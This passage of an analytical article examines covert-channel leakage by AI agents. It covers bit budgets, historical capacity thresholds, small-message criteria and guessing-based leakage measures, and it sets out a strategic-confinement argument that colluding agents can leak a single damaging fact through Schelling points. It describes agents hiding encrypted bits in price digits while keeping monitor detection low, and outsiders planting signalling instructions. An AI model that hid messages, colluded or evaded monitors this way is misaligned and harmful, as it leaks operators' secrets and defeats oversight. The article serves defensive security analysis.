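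Under the strictest controls in Tailor's tests, a trained decoder did no better than guessing, although an estimate of mutual information still reached 0.064 bits. Tailor also tested colluding agents that searched for better ways to encode a secret while keeping their messages useful. The decoder's largest advantage was five percentage points, but a separate leakage score reached 2.585 bits, equivalent to a choice among six options. An operator setting a leakage budget from these tests would be safer using the 2.585-bit figure.

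Some operators will not want to reveal their rules to outsiders. Tailor proposes that an outside auditor could instead demand evidence about randomly chosen messages. If a fraction f of the accepted messages are invalid, m independent checks will find at least one invalid message with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. If 1% are invalid, 300 checks will find at least one 95% of the time. The checks cannot find information hidden in messages that follow all the rules.

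## Does a small capacity mean little harm?

A bit budget limits how much an agent can leak, but someone must decide how many bits are acceptable. In the US criteria for trusted computers, *A Guideline on Covert Channels* called anything over 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and considered channels under 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. Gligor read this as a policy of eliminating channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible, reducing those that remain to 1 bit per second where possible, and ignoring anything below 0.1.

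### What 0.1 bits per second allows

A channel of 0.1 bits per second can carry 8,640 bits a day, enough for 33 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Gligor acknowledged that the figures were "not justified based on any specific policy" and gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data.

In one example, a system creates 64-bit keys for eight-hour sessions. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. In the other, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and an audit would probably catch anyone who used it for that long. Gligor considered this threat negligible, although the channel's capacity is five million times the limit suggested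 for keys.

The Common Criteria, a later scheme for evaluating product security, sets no fixed thresholds. It leaves the definition of "secure" to each product's own requirements, according to *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016).

Bits per second are also an awkward unit for agents. At 100 calls a day, a threshold of 0.1 bits per second allows 86.4 bits per call. The courier booking with free cents, seconds and coordinates can carry only 38 bits, so an operator who followed the old policy would ignore it. If arranging a delivery takes five calls, the threshold allows 432 bits per delivery, enough to leak a 256-bit key each time.

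The result also depends on the period over which the rate is averaged. Suppose those five calls take two minutes and the agent is then idle until the next job. During the two minutes it can send 190 bits, or 1.6 bits per second, which is above even the 1-bit limit. Averaged over the whole day, its rate is 0.04 bits per second. Limits per call and per task avoid this problem.

### Short messages

Capacity describes what a channel can carry in the long run, which may say little about a short secret. The designers of the pump gave an extreme example in *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994). The first bit takes one tick of a clock to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

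C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0

as n grows. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another channel in the paper carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero.

The mitigator that doubles its interval after every miss also has a long-run leakage rate of zero, but the limit calculated earlier allows it to leak up to about 361 bits in the first year, more than a 256-bit key.

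Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion, for use alongside capacity. The designer decides what to tolerate based on the hidden message's length, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity (how accurately it arrives). They recommended no particular values, since a system with more sensitive data needs a stricter criterion.

Transmission errors matter more for some secrets than for others. If an agent sends a 256-bit key without error correction and 1% of the bits arrive wrong, the received key will typically have two or three wrong bits. There are only about 2.8 million ways to correct up to three bits, so a computer that can test each candidate key will soon find the right one. If 10% of the bits are wrong, there are more than 10³⁵ possible corrections, too many to test, and the key is useless. An agent with time to send about twice as many bits could avoid this by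 using an error-correcting code. A yes-or-no fact sent at the same error rate needs no correction, because it is still right nine times out of ten.

Carrara and Adams (2016), in *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish two kinds of system. A fixed-source system fails once a small, fixed amount of information, such as a signing key, gets out. A continuous-source system fails only if information leaks fast enough. One of Carrara's examples of the second kind is a company that files for patents. Its secrets will become public anyway, and a slow leak would not reveal enough of them before they stopped mattering.

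The manufacturer's agent might handle both next week's delivery schedule, which is soon out of date, and the key to the firm's bank account, which may stay valid for years. A limit on bits per day could be enough to protect the schedule, but the key also needs a limit on the total number of bits.

For fixed-source systems, Carrara recommends auditing and measuring the channels by steganographic capacity, the amount a sender can get through before a monitor's chance of detecting it reaches a chosen level. The earlier agent hides encrypted data in the last digits of some prices and keeps the monitor's detection rate within five percentage points of its false-alarm rate. It needs 78 digits to send a 256-bit key. Under the square-root law, it cannot use that many until it has made about half a million calls, which would take more than 13 years at 100 calls a day. But it can send a yes-or-no fact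 within the first 100 calls. An agent that exactly reproduces the innocent digit frequencies, at 2.42 bits per digit, could send the whole key in about 106 calls with no risk of detection from those frequencies.

### The chance of guessing right

Mutual information is an average, so a minor leak and a serious one can have the same value. Suppose an agent holds a random 64-bit password and makes one call that contains a 64-bit number. One version always puts the password's last bit in the number. Another sends the whole password one time in 64 and otherwise sends zero. Both leak about one bit on average, but someone who reads the number has a one in 2⁶³ chance of guessing the password from the first version and about a one in 64 chance from the second. If 1,000 firms each used the first version, almost certainly no passwords would be exposed. If they all used the second, about 16 would be.

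In 2009, Smith proposed measuring leaks by this chance, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. The vulnerability of a secret X is the probability of guessing it correctly in one try:

V(X) = max p(x)

After the attacker has seen an output Y, it becomes

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs and each maximum is over the possible secrets. Smith's objection to entropy is that it can be very high even when one guess will probably succeed. For example, suppose half of all users keep a known default password and the rest choose a random one of 128 bits. The entropy is 65 bits, but an attacker who tries the default gets in half the time.

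Shannon's measure can give the lower score to the leak that makes a secret easier to guess. In *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs*, Ngo and Huisman (2013) discuss two of Smith's programs, each of which handles a random 64-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise outputs 1. It leaks 8.17 bits by Shannon's measure and gives an attacker more than a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret. The second always reveals the last nine bits, so it leaks more by Shannon's measure, but the attacker has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the whole secret.

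One-guess vulnerability can also mislead. Leakage in bits is usually calculated as log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)], so a program that doubles the chance of a correct guess scores one bit. A password checker does this by revealing whether one particular guess is right. So does a program that reveals whether the secret is in the upper or lower half of its range. But an attacker who can keep halving the range will find a 64-bit secret in 64 questions, while one who can only check guesses might need 2⁶⁴. Shannon's measure works better here because it gives the checker almost zero bits and the halving program one. Ngo and Huisman conclude that probably no single measure is right for every case.

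An operator can easily calculate both measures. In the earlier planted-secret test, the receiver guessed a yes-or-no secret correctly in 240 of 400 sessions. The mutual information is only 0.029 bits. Smith's measure gives 0.26 bits, because the chance of a correct guess rose from 50% to 60%. The percentages are easier to relate to harm, since they show how often a courier firm would be right about the manufacturer's finances.

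### Choosing the most damaging fact

The key and the password are secrets that the attacker wants in full. In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considered a sender that reads a confidential record and chooses what to leak from it. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can close the channel completely without making the sender useless, so a little reliable signalling remains. In Lampson's billing example, the customer might be able to check only that the bill is plausible.
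2. The sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about the data and about each other.
3. The record contains a short fact that would do great harm if it got out, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan.
4. The sender and receiver would both pick that fact without discussing it, because it stands out to both of them. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point.

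If all four hold, the channel only has to carry the answer, which may take a single bit. It doesn't have to carry the record or even identify which fact the answer is about. Limiting the number of bits then no longer limits the harm. Lampson's fallback of reducing the capacity delays the leak of a full record far more than the leak of one fact.

A channel with a small capacity can still do harm if the program using it can interpret the data, as Gligor's satellite example shows. A program that copies the images pixel by pixel would leak less than 0.2% of them an hour. But a foreign government may only want to know whether the wheat crop has failed. A model that can interpret the images could answer that with one bit, which the same channel can send in a ten-thousandth of a second.

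One could describe this as ordinary data compression, with common sense as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt partly accepts this description and acknowledges that researchers on quantitative information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an attacker. The note's narrower point is that designers often treat a limit on leakage as a limit on harm, which is justified only if the sender will not use the remaining capacity to leak the most damaging fact.

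According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't have enough in common to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

### Do the conditions protect an operator?

An agent that isn't strategic can still leak the most damaging fact, because an outsider can decide what to look for and plant an instruction telling the agent to signal, for example, whether the firm is short of cash. Schroeder de Witt writes that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record, but the author of a Trojan horse could have one. A language model can also find the damaging fact in records the outsider has never seen.

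Unintended leaks are a problem for this condition too. The agents in AgentTell revealed private facts even though they had no strategy for harming the user. A low bank balance can affect an agent's offers because it matters to the firm, and the firm wants to hide it for the same reason.

A lack of shared context between sender and receiver is a more serious obstacle to a hidden message. If the agent might be signalling any of 16 facts, identifying which one takes four more bits. The receiver also has to know what each value means. If a price of $42.75 is as likely to mean "yes" as "no", the courier firm learns nothing from it. Some signals have an obvious meaning, such as a low offer from a firm with little money, but the last digit of a price does not.

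Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models converged on the same choice in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that whether independent agents can agree on a compatible scheme depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. The games make the premise plausible, but they don't show that two models would pick the same damaging fact from a private record and agree on which price means "yes". Two copies of one model seem more likely to do this than an agent and a courier firm that have never dealt with each other.

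The capacity condition is hard to meet for short facts. If only one firm in 100 is insolvent, the entropy of that fact is 0.08 bits, so a capacity of just a tenth of a bit exceeds it. Keeping the capacity below the entropy doesn't fully protect a secret. When a fact is equally likely to be true or false, half a bit of information can let the receiver guess it correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets the stricter requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the fact.

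That requirement applies to all the calls together, because a receiver can average out the noise across them. If a yes-or-no signal arrives correctly 60% of the time, a receiver who takes the majority answer from 25 calls about the same fact will be right about 85% of the time.

### Long secrets and short ones

Many secrets are much longer than one bit, and for these an ordinary capacity limit still helps. The table shows how many calls an agent needs to leak one if it can hide four bits or one bit in each call, with no errors and a code the receiver already knows.

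| Secret | Bits | Calls at 4 bits | Calls at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm is short of cash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 16 suppliers it will drop | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A six-digit passcode | 19.9 | 5 | 20 |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 64 | 256 |
| A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 16,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Reducing the capacity from four bits to one means that leaking the key takes four times as many calls, but the yes-or-no fact still takes only one. A bit budget has a similar effect. With the earlier bucket, which holds 60 bits and drains 40 a day, leaking the key takes about five days. If the firm replaces the key every day, the receiver can learn at most 100 bits of each key and must guess the other 156, which is impossible in practice. But the firm's cash shortage could still leak in the first call, and the firm can't replace that fact.

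Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity limits often work when the harm is spread over many bits of a record. For example, a clinic's agent might know which of 1,000 patients have a condition that affects one in 100. Revealing every patient's status takes about 81 bits, and naming one patient who has the condition takes about ten, so a total limit of ten bits would protect most of the patients. But if the agent books a separate appointment for each patient, the booking identifies the patient, and one hidden bit can reveal the diagnosis.

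A single bit also gives the receiver no supporting evidence. A courier firm that learns of the cash shortage can demand payment in advance, but it can't prove the shortage to a newspaper or a court. Someone who wants to expose fraud or copy a design needs documents, which take thousands of bits. The protection a capacity limit gives therefore depends on what the receiver could do with a short answer.

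Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as agents become more capable. Better monitors mainly help detect channels and reduce their capacity, while better agents can make more use of whatever capacity remains. Operators also sometimes test for collusion by posing as one of the colluding parties, and this stops working if agents can verify each other's identity. But a more capable monitor could also find the short, damaging facts in a record before an agent reads it, a use the note does not discuss.

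The note suggests that defences may have to rely on agents' incentives and on controlling what the agents know in common, but describes the tools for this as unclear. Where the task allows it, withholding the damaging fact from the agent is simpler. For example, an agent haggling with a courier needs only a maximum price that does not depend on the bank balance.
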